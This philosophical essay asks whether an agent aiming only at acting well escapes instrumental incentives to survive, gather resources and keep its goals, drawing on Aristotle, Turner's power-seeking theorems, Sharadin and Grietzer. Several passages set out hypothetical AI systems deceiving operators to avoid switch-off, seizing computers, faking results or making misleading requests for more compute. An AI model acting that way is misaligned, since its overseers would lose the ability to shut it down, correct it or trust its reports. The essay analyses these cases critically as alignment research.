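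Elijah Millgram's example of a car salesman raises a doubt about whether anyone can really want something merely because wanting it would be useful. The salesman takes a pill to make himself want moonroofs, so that he can sell them with more enthusiasm. If he loses his job and his employer offers him a car with a cheap moonroof, he will remember why he took the pill and keep his money. Millgram concludes that the salesman never really wanted a moonroof. Nguyen replies that the salesman needed only to have the desire, not to act on it, whereas a player must try to win in order to experience the struggle. This reply is persuasive because the player's reason for having the desire is also a reason to act on it.

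In a later exchange, Millgram objects that games are a poor guide to life because their goals are fixed in advance, while in life people have to decide what to aim at. Nguyen answers in *Games Unlike Life* (2023) that players also deliberate about their ends when they reflect on which games to play. Elisabeth Camp makes nearly the opposite objection, that games are not very special. She points out that people regularly take up knitting or kickboxing for their health or to meet others. In *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"* (2023), she adds that Nguyen's analysis still relies on an enduring agent with goals of its own, who adopts the temporary goals and later drops them.

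Camp's second point limits what games can show about acting well. A striving player might play for health, and the activity then serves a further product. The player also welcomes obstacles for the sake of overcoming them. In war, this would be the attitude of Aristotle's man who makes enemies in order to have battles, not that of the soldier at the pass. Games do show that an agent can commit completely to a goal and then drop it without regret, but whether the agent acts well in doing this depends on the larger agency that took up the goal.

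### Goals, stopping points and wanting more

Three questions bring out how the accounts differ.

| Account | Are there goals to meet or miss? | Is there a natural stopping point? | Can one want more of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setiya's atelic activities | Yes, in the projects that accompany them; one can also do the activity itself well or badly | No | Yes, and doing it never uses it up |
| Brewer's dialectical activities | Yes, in particular tasks; nobody fully meets the ideal | No, because there is always more to understand | Yes, especially in the sense of doing it better |
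| MacIntyre's practices | Yes, set by shared standards | Yes for one game or portrait, but not for chess or painting | Yes, and one can also want more of the external goods |
| Suits and Nguyen's games | Yes, winning or another set goal | Yes, when the game ends | Yes, but trying to prolong a game can spoil it |

None of these accounts removes goals from the activity. Even the stroller has to avoid the pond, and a parent who didn't mind whether the children ate could hardly be said to value parenting. The accounts differ in how much the activity's value depends on success. The striving player can lose and still get everything she played for, while a painter whose portraits are all bad has missed one of the goods she was painting for.

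Whether an activity has a stopping point depends partly on how we divide up what people do. A game of chess ends at checkmate, but a person can go on playing chess for a lifetime. If a player's opponent has to leave at move thirty, she has still had thirty moves of the struggle, though she may be annoyed not to know who would have won. Setiya's distinction lets us describe both what she loses and what she keeps. We couldn't do this if we had to classify the afternoon as only one kind of activity.

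Wanting more can mean wanting a greater quantity or wanting to do the thing better. In *Talbot Brewer Responds* (2011), Brewer argues that theoretical reflection aims at understanding the world and our place in it rather than at propositional knowledge, which can be trivial even in large quantities. Someone with this aim would gain little by memorizing the telephone directory. But a desire to understand better may also have no limit, and more time or better instruments might help satisfy it.

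The boy at the Monopoly board wanted to play longer, so he made sure that neither player could finish. A more experienced player wins when she can, even though this ends a game she is enjoying, and she may then ask for another. The rules of chess determine when a game is over, but not how many games she has reason to play.

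## The argument that praxis removes instrumental incentives

Someone who plays chess for the sake of playing loses little if the game breaks off at move thirty. If an agent's ultimate end were acting well, an interruption might cost it just as little. This suggests an argument that such an agent would lack the usual reasons to protect itself, gather resources and gain control:

1. Instrumental incentives come from ends that an agent has still to attain, and for which survival, resources or control are useful means.
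2. The end of *praxis* is acting well, and an agent attains it in acting well, not afterwards.
3. An agent organized as *praxis* has no ultimate end of another kind.

This agent therefore has no ultimate ground for instrumental incentives, though it may still have more local reasons. The soldier at the pass has a reason to stay alive until morning, because he cannot hold it if he is dead. But this reason comes from what courage requires of him that night, and it lapses when the city no longer needs him there.

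Premise 1 matches the views of Bostrom and Fourie, who both trace the incentives to an end not yet achieved. Fourie adds that an AI system's training, users and surroundings can also interact by accident to produce behaviour that looks self-protective, even though the system's end does not require it. The argument does not rule this out, because it concerns only an agent's reasons, not every possible cause of its behaviour.

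Premise 2 is slightly stronger than Aristotle's statement that good action is its own end. His statement means that the end is not a separate product, but the premise also requires acting well to be complete while the agent is still acting. Playing a sonata meets only the first condition, because it has no separate product but is not complete until the last bar.

Premise 3 excludes even some agents that have keeping their commitments as a final goal. Bostrom describes an agent that could make better deals if others trusted it. It might therefore make keeping its earlier commitments a final goal, and let others verify that it has this goal. This agent might keep its promises as reliably as the borrower does, but if it also wants as many paperclips as possible, it still has reason to survive and gather metal.

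One objection to premise 1 is that an end already attained can still give an agent an incentive to continue, as when a woman who has seen the sea wants her sight to last. An objection to premise 2 is that an agent may need money or influence before it can act well at all. The soldier's wish to save the city challenges premise 3, as does the claim that every agent maximizes some utility function, whatever it does.

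### The incentive to finish

The argument is most convincing when someone interrupts the agent. Suppose a builder values a finished house at 100 and an unfinished one at nothing, and the effort of each of the hundred days of work subtracts half a point. On the first morning she stands to gain 50 by carrying on, and by the last morning she stands to gain 99.5 from a single day's work. Because she has not yet reached her end, her incentive to finish is also a reason to avoid interruption, and it grows until the house is complete and then disappears. If she always has another house under way, she will nearly always have something to lose by stopping.

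The woman looking at the sea has no such incentive. If a friend calls her away after ten minutes, she has already seen the sea, and an eleventh minute would not have made that more true. She may be sorry not to see more of it, but her complaint differs from that of the builder, who has worked for ninety-nine days and has no house.

The same reasoning applies to an agent's wish to keep its goals. If someone takes away a builder's desire for a house halfway through the work, the house will probably not get built, but changing a person's character after they have acted well does not make that act any worse. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) goes further and argues that instrumental rationality does not require any agent to preserve its goals. If this is right, the usual argument that agents will protect their goals is weak even for the builder.

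Seeing is an easy example, but whether acting well resembles it depends on how we describe the agent's end. If the borrower's end is to repay the whole loan herself, she has not attained it after three of the ten instalments, and she has the builder's incentive to finish. If her end is to deal with her lender as she should, she has already been doing that for three months. She still has to plan for the fourth payment, because she would stop doing that if she spent the money on a holiday. But if the bank freezes her account through no fault of hers, she may have done everything that acting well required. And if the lender forgives the debt, she no longer has a reason to find the money, whereas someone who wanted above all to have made ten payments would be disappointed.

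Suppose an officer with the authority to do so recalls the soldier and sends another man to hold the pass. An agent that cared only about whether the city survives would refuse to leave if it thought its own chances of holding the pass were slightly better than the replacement's. The soldier may make the same comparison, but he also has to ask whether it is his place to refuse. Disobeying a reasonable order may not be acting well, even if he is the better fighter.

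Even if this reply is right, an agent can still have reasons to resist interruption. If a hospital manager tells a surgeon to stop in the middle of an operation, with the patient's chest still open, acting well almost certainly requires her to carry on until the patient is safe. Her reason is what would happen to the patient, not that her own activity would be incomplete. So premise 2, if true, removes only a general reason to resist interruption, one that would apply in any task. A good agent would still have particular reasons to resist in some cases, and an agent with poor judgment might think it had such reasons when it did not.

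### A small model of switch-off

A small model helps to separate the features of *praxis* that might remove an incentive. An agent learns that its operators are about to switch it off. It can allow this and end in the state Off, or prevent it and then choose between two other final states, A and B. We know nothing about what the agent values, so we assign each final state a value independently and at random from the same continuous range, which makes ties negligible.

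Suppose first that the values belong to the three final states. Each state has a one in three chance of being the best. The agent does best to prevent switch-off if the best state is A or B, which has a probability of 2/3. If preventing switch-off left it with 99 states to choose from, the probability would be 99/100.

Now suppose that the agent values only what it does, not where it ends up. It then assigns values to sequences of two acts. One way to count these is to imagine that after switch-off the agent can still choose between two moves, neither of which has any effect. There are then four sequences, two of which begin with allowing switch-off, so the probability that preventing it is best falls to 1/2.

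This result depends on the idle moves. If the agent can't act after being switched off, allowing switch-off is a complete sequence by itself, and only three sequences remain. Two of them begin with preventing switch-off, so the probability of preventing it is 2/3 again.

In the last version, only the present act has value. The agent compares allowing switch-off with preventing it and gives no weight to its later choices, so the probability that it prevents switch-off is 1/2, even if doing so would make a thousand further acts possible.

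| What has value | Ways to proceed after allowing | Ways to proceed after preventing | Probability that preventing is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final states | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Sequences of acts, counting idle moves | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Sequences of acts, if switch-off ends all acting | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| The present act only | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Valuing acts instead of outcomes is therefore not enough to remove an agent's bias towards preventing switch-off. An agent that values whole sequences of its own acts, and cannot act once switched off, favours preventing switch-off exactly as often as one that values final states. The bias reliably disappears only when the later choices an act makes possible add nothing to its value.

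An agent of this last kind can still consider consequences. The surgeon can judge that walking out now would be a terrible act because of what it would do to the patient, without counting the value of the operations she might perform next year. This separation is sometimes hard to maintain. If her next operation is another patient's only hope, letting someone remove her today would foreseeably lead to that patient's death, so her later acts count again because of what they would do for other people.

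Even where the bias disappears, a probability of 1/2 is not reassuring, since half of these randomly chosen agents would prevent their own switch-off because they happen to value that act more. Random values do not describe any particular agent, let alone one with practical wisdom. The model shows only whether the structure of an agent's values favours one option before we know what the values are. Whether an agent that acts well would allow switch-off depends on whether that is the right thing to do.

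### From the model to the theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved the theorems about shuffled rewards that Thorstad criticizes. They define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, how well it could do from there on average, across many possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only receive whatever reward that state happens to carry. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. (This 2/3 is an amount of reward, and it is a coincidence that the probability in the switch-off model is the same.)

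Their result about shutdown concerns agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. That average depends on where the agent ends up, not on the states it passes through on the way. If there are at least three states in which the agent could stay forever, then for any one of them, most ways of shuffling the rewards make it best to end up somewhere else. A robot will therefore tend not to stay idle in the middle of a room, though it may still pass through. But it cannot leave shutdown, so it will tend not to enter it at all. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, the player usually does better by avoiding the ghosts, even under reward functions unrelated to the game's usual score. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

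This result corresponds to the first version of the model, but with many more states. The paper also has a counterpart to the last version. If the agent cares only about the reward in the next state, and every state's reward is drawn from the same distribution, going left and going right are equally likely to be best, however many states lie beyond each. This case differs from the surgeon's because the agent still values a state and is short-sighted, whereas she looks ahead to what will happen to her patient.

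Turner later showed that the theorems do not depend on this formal setting but on what kind of thing is assigned utility. His example is an agent that changes one pixel of an image at each step. If it changes a particular pixel first, it "dies", meaning that nothing it does afterwards affects what it sees. If its utility depends on the whole series of images it sees, nearly all shuffles of the utilities favour survival, because the agent has a great many possible series if it survives and only one if it dies. If utility depends only on the final state, survival still has an advantage, but a smaller one.

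The advantage of survival disappears if utility attaches to the complete history of acts and observations and the environment is deterministic. Turner claims that, for any such utility function and any two first acts, the number of shuffled versions under which one act is strictly better equals the number under which the other is. A dead agent's moves have no effect, but they still make its histories different, so there are as many histories after death as after survival. These are the idle moves in the second version of the model, and the advantage of survival returns if we stop counting them. Turner also observes that one can turn utility over acts and observations into utility over observations alone by recording each act in the next observation. So we cannot tell whether an agent has the incentive just by checking whether its utility function includes acts.

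All these results give every shuffle the same weight. Turner and colleagues note that people are more likely to specify some reward functions than others, since designers usually try to specify a good one, though they add that it may be hard to find one that avoids harmful power-seeking. A randomly chosen utility function over acts and observations produces behaviour that looks like twitching, which nobody would build an agent to do. The goals that people would actually give an agent have much more structure, so the absence of a bias among random goals is also little comfort.

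Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* reaches a related result without using the idea of *praxis*. Gallow considers an ideally rational agent with random desires about how the world might be, and asks which acts it would choose more often than chance. The agent favours acts that leave less to luck, preserve its desires, or leave it more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or resources, because these do not always leave more choices. The switch-off model fits this finding. Its first agent favours preventing switch-off because this leads to two states instead of one, and the agent would favour switch-off if the operators' button led to three states.

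Particular desires can also give an agent reason to avoid the usual means. In Gallow's example, an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources, because that would delay the milk. This agent has an end it has not yet attained, so by premise 1 it is open to instrumental incentives, even though it happens to have little use for more resources.

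### Whether every agent maximizes something

A more general objection is that the distinction is empty if every agent maximizes some utility function. The person who acts well would then be maximizing one too. Her ultimate end would be a high score, and she would seem to have the usual reasons to survive and gather resources.

Arguments that intelligent agents should maximize expected utility often start from the problems inconsistent preferences cause. Suppose a man prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap he prefers. A trader can exchange his apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple. The man ends up with an apple again, three pennies poorer. An agent that avoids every loss of this kind will behave as though it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

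Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, argued in 2018 that this tells us very little about what the agent will do. As AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* recounts, he began by observing that any behaviour is consistent with maximizing expected utility, even that of a creature that just twitches. For any agent, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 whenever the agent does what it would in fact do in a given situation and 0 whenever it does anything else. The twitching creature maximizes its function by twitching, but it has no interest in acquiring the means to twitch more. The fact that it maximizes utility therefore doesn't imply that it would resist shutdown.

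Such a description can bring the incentives back if an agent really tries to maximize the score it assigns. Suppose an agent always allows switch-off when its operators ask, and we award it one point for each move that matches this policy. If it allows switch-off, it scores 1 and makes no further moves. If it prevents switch-off, it misses that point but can earn one on each of its next ten moves, for a total of 10. An agent that really tried to maximize this total would therefore prevent switch-off, which the original agent never does. To describe the original agent correctly, we have to award nothing for any move after its first departure from the policy. Preventing switch-off then scores 0, and allowing it scores 1.

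So some utility functions provide a reason to survive and others do not. A function that correctly describes an agent's behaviour cannot add an incentive that the behaviour lacks, because we constructed the function from that behaviour. The incentive appears only if the agent takes the function's total as its goal and looks for ways to increase it. The borrower pays each instalment because she owes the money, even though each payment might also get the maximum score on a suitable function.

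The Gradient accepts that any policy can be rewritten as a utility function, and therefore defines consequentialist agents more narrowly. The utility such an agent assigns to a complete history of the world depends very little on whether it performs the act it is considering, as long as the rest of the history stays the same. If the builder wants only a house, she will rank two histories about equally when she lays the roof in one, her neighbour lays it in the other, and they are otherwise as similar as possible. The borrower will rank two histories very differently when she repays the lender in one and her uncle pays the lender the same money on the same day in the other, because she keeps her promise only in the first.

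This partly answers the worry that a kept promise is just another product. Even if we call it an outcome, nobody else can bring it about for her, so the test still separates her from the builder. But the test does not settle how she would respond to a threat of being switched off. An agent that wanted to perform as many honest acts as possible would also care who performed them, and it would have a strong reason to stay switched on. To rule this out, we need to know that the agent is not trying to increase the number of honest acts it performs.

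The Gradient also concedes that a utility function for someone who reasons this way would look unnatural, since its terms would mix acts and outcomes in complicated ways. A critic might infer that such agents are artificial. It could equally mean that a utility function, even if accurate, is a clumsy way to describe them, just as a list of every position of a dancer's feet would be a clumsy way to describe a waltz.

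Shah's argument leaves open whether capable agents will pursue outcomes. AI Impacts replies that arguments from consistency imply a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, even if they do not guarantee it. This pressure would matter a great deal for an agent that revised itself over time, because the agent might begin with the borrower's concerns and end with a score to maximize. But such a change in the agent's ends would not show that it had been pursuing a score from the beginning.

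### Reasons to promote a goal

Premise 1 relies on a common view of instrumental reasons: an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin calls this view promotionalism and assumes it is true, but disputes Bostrom's claim that acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal. Whether it does depends on what promoting a goal is, and Sharadin argues that neither of the main philosophical accounts of promotion supports Bostrom's claim.

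According to one account, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more probable, but it is difficult to say what the act should be compared with. Sharadin imagines Artie, who wants a job and can secure it by writing to either the chair of the department or the dean. If he doesn't write to the chair, he will write to the dean. Writing to the chair therefore guarantees him the job, but is no more likely to succeed than not writing to the chair. Comparing the act with doing nothing fails in other cases, because doing nothing is sometimes the best way to get what one wants. Sharadin therefore treats every claim about promotion as a comparison between two acts. Writing to the chair promotes Artie's goal compared with writing to the hostile college president, but not compared with writing to the dean.

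Reasons then become comparative too, so a reason that sounds alarming can be harmless. Almost whatever Brett wants, he has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison. This makes him dangerous only if he is likely to face that choice. Similarly, most goals give an agent a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none, but few agents will have only those two options. A reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones would be much more dangerous, and Sharadin denies that most goals provide it. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

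Bostrom could answer that the million makes success very slightly more certain, since the buyer might drop the dollar on the way to the shop. The agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips reasons the same way. But this would be an extremely weak reason to acquire a million dollars, and the trouble of doing so would easily outweigh it for anyone who minded the trouble.

On the other account, an act promotes a goal if it makes the world fit the goal more closely. Each grain that an agent counts brings the world closer to one in which it has counted all the sand on a beach. Owning more land or machinery does not, unless these are part of the goal. Sharadin admits that more resources might still make a complete count more likely, but replies that this objection relies again on probability, which has its own problems. The account based on fit adds little to his case, since agents plainly have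 reasons to acquire things that merely make success more likely.

Open-ended goals are a harder case for Sharadin, because an agent calculating the digits of pi could always benefit from another computer. He replies that nobody has shown that most possible goals are open-ended. He also distinguishes having resources from pursuing them, since pursuing an enormous fortune is difficult and can end in disaster. This second reply is weaker when applied to a very capable agent, whose attempts would be less likely to fail.

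His comparative method also works less well for survival than for resources. An agent deciding how much money to acquire usually has moderate options, but an agent facing being switched off may have only two, to allow it or to prevent it. Even the modest goal of buying gum gives the agent a reason to prevent it, at least until the agent has the gum.

Sharadin leaves the agent with goals to promote and argues that promoting them will seldom require extreme means. The argument from *praxis* depends on the agent's ultimate end not being something it promotes. If a borrower's end is to deal honestly with the lender in front of her, she can do so now, and there is nothing further to promote. But if we give an agent the goal of performing as many honest acts as it can over the next ten years, Sharadin's account implies that staying switched on rather than being switched off promotes that goal.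 The agent then has a reason to stay on, even though each of those acts would be complete in itself.

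## Whether valuing an activity gives a reason to prolong it

The woman looking at the sea has already seen it, but she may still want to stay for another hour. If someone threatened to blind her, she would have a strong reason to stop them, even though her seeing so far was complete. Similarly, an agent might regard each good act as complete and still want to perform many more. It would then have an incentive to continue, meaning a reason to avoid being stopped so that it could do more of the activity it values.

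A builder's incentive to finish ends when the house is built, but nothing in an activity like seeing ends the incentive to continue. Setiya recommended inexhaustible activities to people who felt empty after finishing their projects. But because these activities cannot be used up, an agent that wants as much of one as possible will never have enough.

Suppose an agent values each day on which it acts well at 1, and every night there is a one in ten chance that its operators will switch it off for good. It can expect ten such days, including today. If it spent today deceiving the operators and so reduced the nightly chance to one in a hundred, today would be worth nothing, but the expected total would rise to 99. Every one of those days could be complete in Aristotle's sense, and the agent would still have as clear a reason to deceive as the robot that wants to win as many chess games as possible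 has.

### The good person's wish to live

Book IX, chapter 4 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* contains good evidence that virtuous people want to go on living. Aristotle derives the marks of friendship from a good man's attitude to himself. We want a friend to exist and live for the friend's own sake, and the good man wants the same for himself, especially for the part of him that thinks. He enjoys his own company because his memories are pleasant and his hopes for the future are good. But people who have done many terrible things shrink from life and even kill themselves.

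In Chapter 9, Aristotle explains why existence is good to a good person. Human life consists chiefly in perceiving and thinking, so to want to live is to want to be active in these ways. Someone who sees or thinks is also aware of doing so, and this awareness is pleasant when the life is good. Aristotle uses this point to argue that a happy person needs friends. He adds that continuous activity is hard alone and easier in company, so he seems to assume that a happy person has reason to want the activity to be continuous. In Book X, one advantage he finds in contemplation is that people can keep it up longer than anything else they do.

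Aristotle's definition of happiness in Book I also requires a complete life, because a single good day does not make a person happy. This requirement fits awkwardly with his claim that someone who is living well has already lived well. But a complete life need not be as long as possible. If a life can be long enough to be complete, the requirement gives a young person a reason to want more years without giving an old person a reason to want to live for centuries.

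In Book III, Aristotle says that the more virtuous and happy a man is, the more the prospect of death will pain him, because his life is the most worth living and he knows what he is giving up. Aristotle therefore accepts that a good person has an incentive to go on living. He denies that this makes the man less brave, and suggests that he may be braver because he chooses noble deeds in war despite what he stands to lose.

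### One great act or many small ones

In chapter 8 of Book IX, Aristotle says that a good person will die for his friends or his country if he has to. He would choose a year of noble life over many years of humdrum existence, and "one great and noble action" over many trivial ones. He will give up money so that his friends can have more, and will give up honours and public office for them too. He may even leave a noble deed to a friend, since causing a friend to act can be nobler than acting himself.

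Someone who simply wanted to perform as many noble acts as possible would behave differently. If he and a friend were equally able to lead an embassy that might end a war, he would want to go himself. He would also avoid dangerous posts in battle to stay available for later ones.

However, the chapter does not rule out that the good man is trying to maximize something. Aristotle explains the sacrifice by saying that a man who dies for others gains a great prize, and that even in giving things away he takes the larger share of what is noble. A man can prefer quality to quantity and still want as much quality as he can get. Suppose the great act has a value of 100 and each trivial act a value of 1. A man who wanted the highest total would die for the great act if he expected only fifty more trivial ones by living, and he would prefer two great acts to one.

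The passage is more useful as evidence about what a good man is willing to give up. Aristotle calls wealth, honours and the like "objects of competition", which are close to the resources and control that an outcome-seeking agent would want. He thinks nobility is different, because if everyone strove to do the noblest deeds, the community would have what it needed and each person would have the greatest of goods.

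Aristotle condemns the man who makes enemies of his friends in order to have battles, and this is better evidence against maximizing. If a good person aimed at as many brave acts as possible, such a man would sometimes be right. But this does not settle whether the soldier has a reason to stay alive to face dangers that will arise anyway.

### Honouring and promoting

The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes between promoting a value and honouring it. Promoting honesty means bringing about as much of it as possible, while honouring it means acting honestly now, even if a lie would lead to more honesty later. According to Pettit's *Direct Consequentialism Unlimited*, consequentialists think an alternative is right because it promotes the good overall, whether the good is happiness or something else.

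Suppose a clerk keeps a town's accounts honestly, and the mayor wants to replace her with a cousin who will falsify every report. She can keep her post by telling an inspector one lie. If she promotes honesty, she should tell the lie because it will prevent hundreds of others, whereas if she honours honesty, she will not tell it.

If she honours honesty, she would refuse to lie to the inspector even if the hundreds of later lies would be hers and not the cousin's. She might know, for example, that if she loses this post she will end up selling used carts and lying to customers every week. She would still refuse, because she applies the standard to the act she is now considering. If she would tell one lie today in order to tell fewer later, she is promoting her own honesty over her lifetime, and so has a reason to protect her future.

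The clerk can honour honesty and still care what happens next. She can train an honest successor, publish the accounts and tell the inspector what the mayor is planning, and any of these might also save her job.

Honouring honesty does not rule out every kind of resistance, though. She could barricade herself in the office without deceiving anyone. To explain why she shouldn't, we need another value, such as respect for the mayor's lawful authority. An AI system that honoured only honesty might openly refuse to let anyone switch it off, if it had another reason to stay on. But honouring honesty would not give it that reason, since it will tell no lies once it is off.

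Pettit's later work suggests a further difficulty for an agent that only promotes honesty. According to a review of his book *The Robust Demands of the Good*, we value someone's honesty as a disposition "resilient enough to survive situational shifts". An honest friend tells us the truth, and would still do so if it were inconvenient for her and, in many cases, even if it failed to promote the overall good. The townspeople cannot rely on the clerk in this way if she tells the truth only when she calculates that doing so will lead to the most honesty. Even if she always calculates that she should tell the truth, she lacks part of what they value in an honest person. She could try to promote honesty by becoming someone who no longer makes such calculations, but then she would no longer be a pure promoter.

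### Promoting mathematics mathematically

People who love an activity usually care about its future as well as about doing it well today. Peli Grietzer's *After Orthogonality*, an essay in The Gradient, tries to combine the two concerns in the formula "promote x x-ingly". To care about kindness, for example, is to promote kindness kindly.

Grietzer develops the idea from the mathematician Terence Tao's account of good mathematics. Tao lists qualities such as elegance, rigour and strong theorems, but thinks the best work also belongs to a larger story, building on earlier achievements and leading to later ones. On Grietzer's reading, a piece of mathematics is excellent partly because it tends to produce more excellent mathematics. For example, a new proof of an old theorem might introduce a method that other mathematicians use for the next twenty years.

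He compares this with health. A healthy tiger tends to be a healthy tiger five minutes later, because a healthy body maintains itself. This tendency is an essential part of the idea of a healthy tiger, though not a full definition, since healthy human beings have it too.

Grietzer argues that in ordinary circumstances, doing excellent mathematics differs little in practice from choosing whatever mathematical work will lead to the most excellent mathematics. This is his reply to the suggestion that a mathematician does excellent work as a means to a larger total of excellent work. He holds that in any practice with a genuine standard of excellence, the most excellent acts within the practice must also be roughly the best at producing further excellence. He gives an exception in which a billionaire promises mathematics 100 billion dollars if Jacob Lurie, a leading mathematician, does some long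 division by hand. The long division would greatly help the future of mathematics, but it would not be excellent mathematics.

The condition compares only mathematical acts with one another. If we include every possible act, bribing a government or seizing a million computers might lead to more mathematics than any proof. Grietzer takes the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright's work on fraud to show that scientists devoted to maximizing truth would predictably resort to fraud and propaganda. Scientists who promote science only by doing it leave their colleagues to decide which contributions should last. This gives the AI mathematician a reason not to take over the world's computers, provided that taking them over does not itself count as doing mathematics.

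Grietzer also doubts that the promoter has a definite total to maximize. If Aristotle's works are among the greatest achievements in philosophy, should we fill the universe with copies of classical Greece so that people keep writing them? Should long traditions count for more than short ones, and should we discount those that repeat each other? He thinks any answers would be arbitrary. A philosopher at work does not need them, because she only has to compare ways her own field might develop.

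This weakens the example of the agent that counted its days, since there may be no such thing as the greatest amount of good philosophy. But comparisons within a field can still give an agent some incentive to continue. An AI philosopher might be unable to judge which of two universes contains more good philosophy, and still be confident that its work on one problem would go better if nobody switched it off next week.

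### A rule for present and future quality

Honesty and kindness have no field of their own, because a person can be honest or kind while doing almost anything. So an agent can't avoid the promoter's conclusions by keeping to acts within the field, as a mathematician might. For a quality like honesty, Grietzer proposes a decision rule that adds two scores. The first depends on how honest the act under consideration is, and the second on the expected total honesty of the agent's own later acts. Both scores have an upper limit, and the second score's limit is lower than the first's. In a note, he suggests that a fuller version could add a third score for other agents' later acts.

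We can illustrate the rule with an AI system that does mathematics. We rate its acts by how good they are as honest mathematical work, with a present score from 0 to 10 and a future score from 0 to 2. An honest proof that is likely to lead to further work might score 9 + 1 = 10. Seizing other people's computers might score 1 + 2 = 3, even if it let the system prove theorems for a million years. The future scores of two acts can differ by at most 2, so no gain in future quality can outweigh a present loss of more than 2.

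When two acts have nearly equal present quality, however, the choice between them still depends on the future score. Suppose the operators plan to switch the system off on Friday. It can spend the whole week polishing its proof, or hand in a slightly less polished one and openly ask for more time. To compare the rule with its rivals, let T be the expected total quality of the system's later acts, and let the future score be 2T/(T + 100). The score is 0 when T is 0 and 1 when T is 100, and it approaches 2 as T grows.

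| Act | Present quality | Expected later total (T) | Pure promoter: present + T | Grietzer's rule | Present act only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish the proof and stop on Friday | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Hand in the proof and ask for more time | 9 | 100 | 109 | 10 | 9 |
| Seize computers | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,001 | about 3 | 1 |

The pure promoter seizes the computers, the agent that values only its present act stops on Friday, and the agent that follows Grietzer's rule asks for more time. This third agent therefore has a weak incentive to continue. Grietzer intends this, because he wants an agent that tries to be honest now and in the future but will not deceive anyone to achieve that.

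Whether a weak incentive is dangerous depends on how far the agent will go. Thorstad points out that the argument for catastrophe requires many agents to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded, not just to pursue some power. Most of us sometimes pursue money without doing anything of the kind. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that survival may help an agent with one of its final goals without helping with the whole set, so we need to know what the goals are and how much weight each has. Grietzer's rule directly limits the weight of the agent's future.

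The rule also fits Aristotle's good person better than either rival does. An agent that valued only its present act would not wish to live or hope for anything in the future. An agent that sought only to promote its own noble acts would die for its friends only if this increased the total. Under Grietzer's rule, dying for one's friends might score 10 + 0, while running away and living another forty years might score 3 + 2. The good person can therefore choose to die for his friends even if he very much wants those forty years.

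But the rule limits only how much difference the future can make, so it is less reassuring when every available act is poor. Suppose the system has botched its work. An honest but clumsy admission might score 2 now and 0 later, while faking the result might score 0.5 now and 2 later, so the system would fake it. To prevent this, a designer would have to rate fraud so far below a clumsy admission that no future score could make up the gap. A scale that also gives mediocre mathematics a low score may not leave enough room for that.

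A series of small steps causes a different problem, because a present loss of 1.5 may be worth accepting today and the same trade may be available again tomorrow. A system could make slightly misleading requests for more computing time every week until it controlled nearly as much as it could have seized. Someone who saw where the requests were leading would rate the later ones very low, and perhaps the first one too. The rule therefore depends heavily on the judgment used to assign the ratings. It does not supply that judgment, which in Aristotle's account belongs to practical wisdom.

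### Whether an agent must keep its ends

An agent might protect its values as well as its existence. Grietzer gives the example of an AI system that values its own corrigibility (its openness to human correction) as a quantity to maximize. The system would have a reason to seize control of the world, because people might otherwise modify it to be less corrigible.

Southan, Ward and Semler reject the general claim that rational agents must protect their goals to achieve them. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* distinguishes means-rationality (adopting suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for reasons). Philosophers usually call the first instrumental rationality, as defined in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013). Arguments like Bostrom's are supposed to apply to intelligent agents with almost any ends, so they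 can appeal only to means-rationality.

In one of the paper's examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone presents it to her. On Monday night she gives up this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a slice that a friend offers. Nobody offers her cake on Monday while she still has the goal, and she no longer has it when she declines the slice. The paper concludes that she never fails to take a means that one of her goals requires.

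The paper argues only that abandoning a goal is not instrumentally irrational. In an online discussion of the paper, Southan accepts that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it and is usually instrumentally rational.

One critic in that discussion adapts another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day and does not press it. The critic argues that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and can see that she won't get one without keeping the goal. The paper anticipates this kind of objection and replies that an agent who abandons a goal cannot fail to achieve it while still having it, since the failure comes only after the goal is gone. The critic answers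 that means-irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means, whether or not the agent goes on to fail.

The critic seems to be right about Marian. She spends the first day painting for the sake of a wall that she is knowingly allowing to remain unfinished, which makes little sense by her own standards. The criticism is weaker in Ronya's case. A person who has an end but won't take the means can become consistent by taking the means or by giving up the end, and Ronya gives up the end outright.

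Other replies concern how an agent evaluates its future. An agent might judge every future day by the goal it has today, or judge each day by the goal it will have on that day. If Marian loses interest in her wall, the wall will be a failure by today's goal, so an agent of the first kind has a reason to keep its goal. An agent of the second kind could do well by adopting a very easy goal, such as leaving the wall alone, which one participant in the discussion finds a strange way for an agent to behave. Southan denies that the argument depends on either way of evaluating the future, because giving up a goal need not satisfy anything as long as it leaves none of the agent's goals unsatisfied. But the first kind of evaluation is a natural way to understand wanting something in the future, and an agent that uses it will normally protect its goals. This fits the bias towards preserving desires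 that Gallow found.

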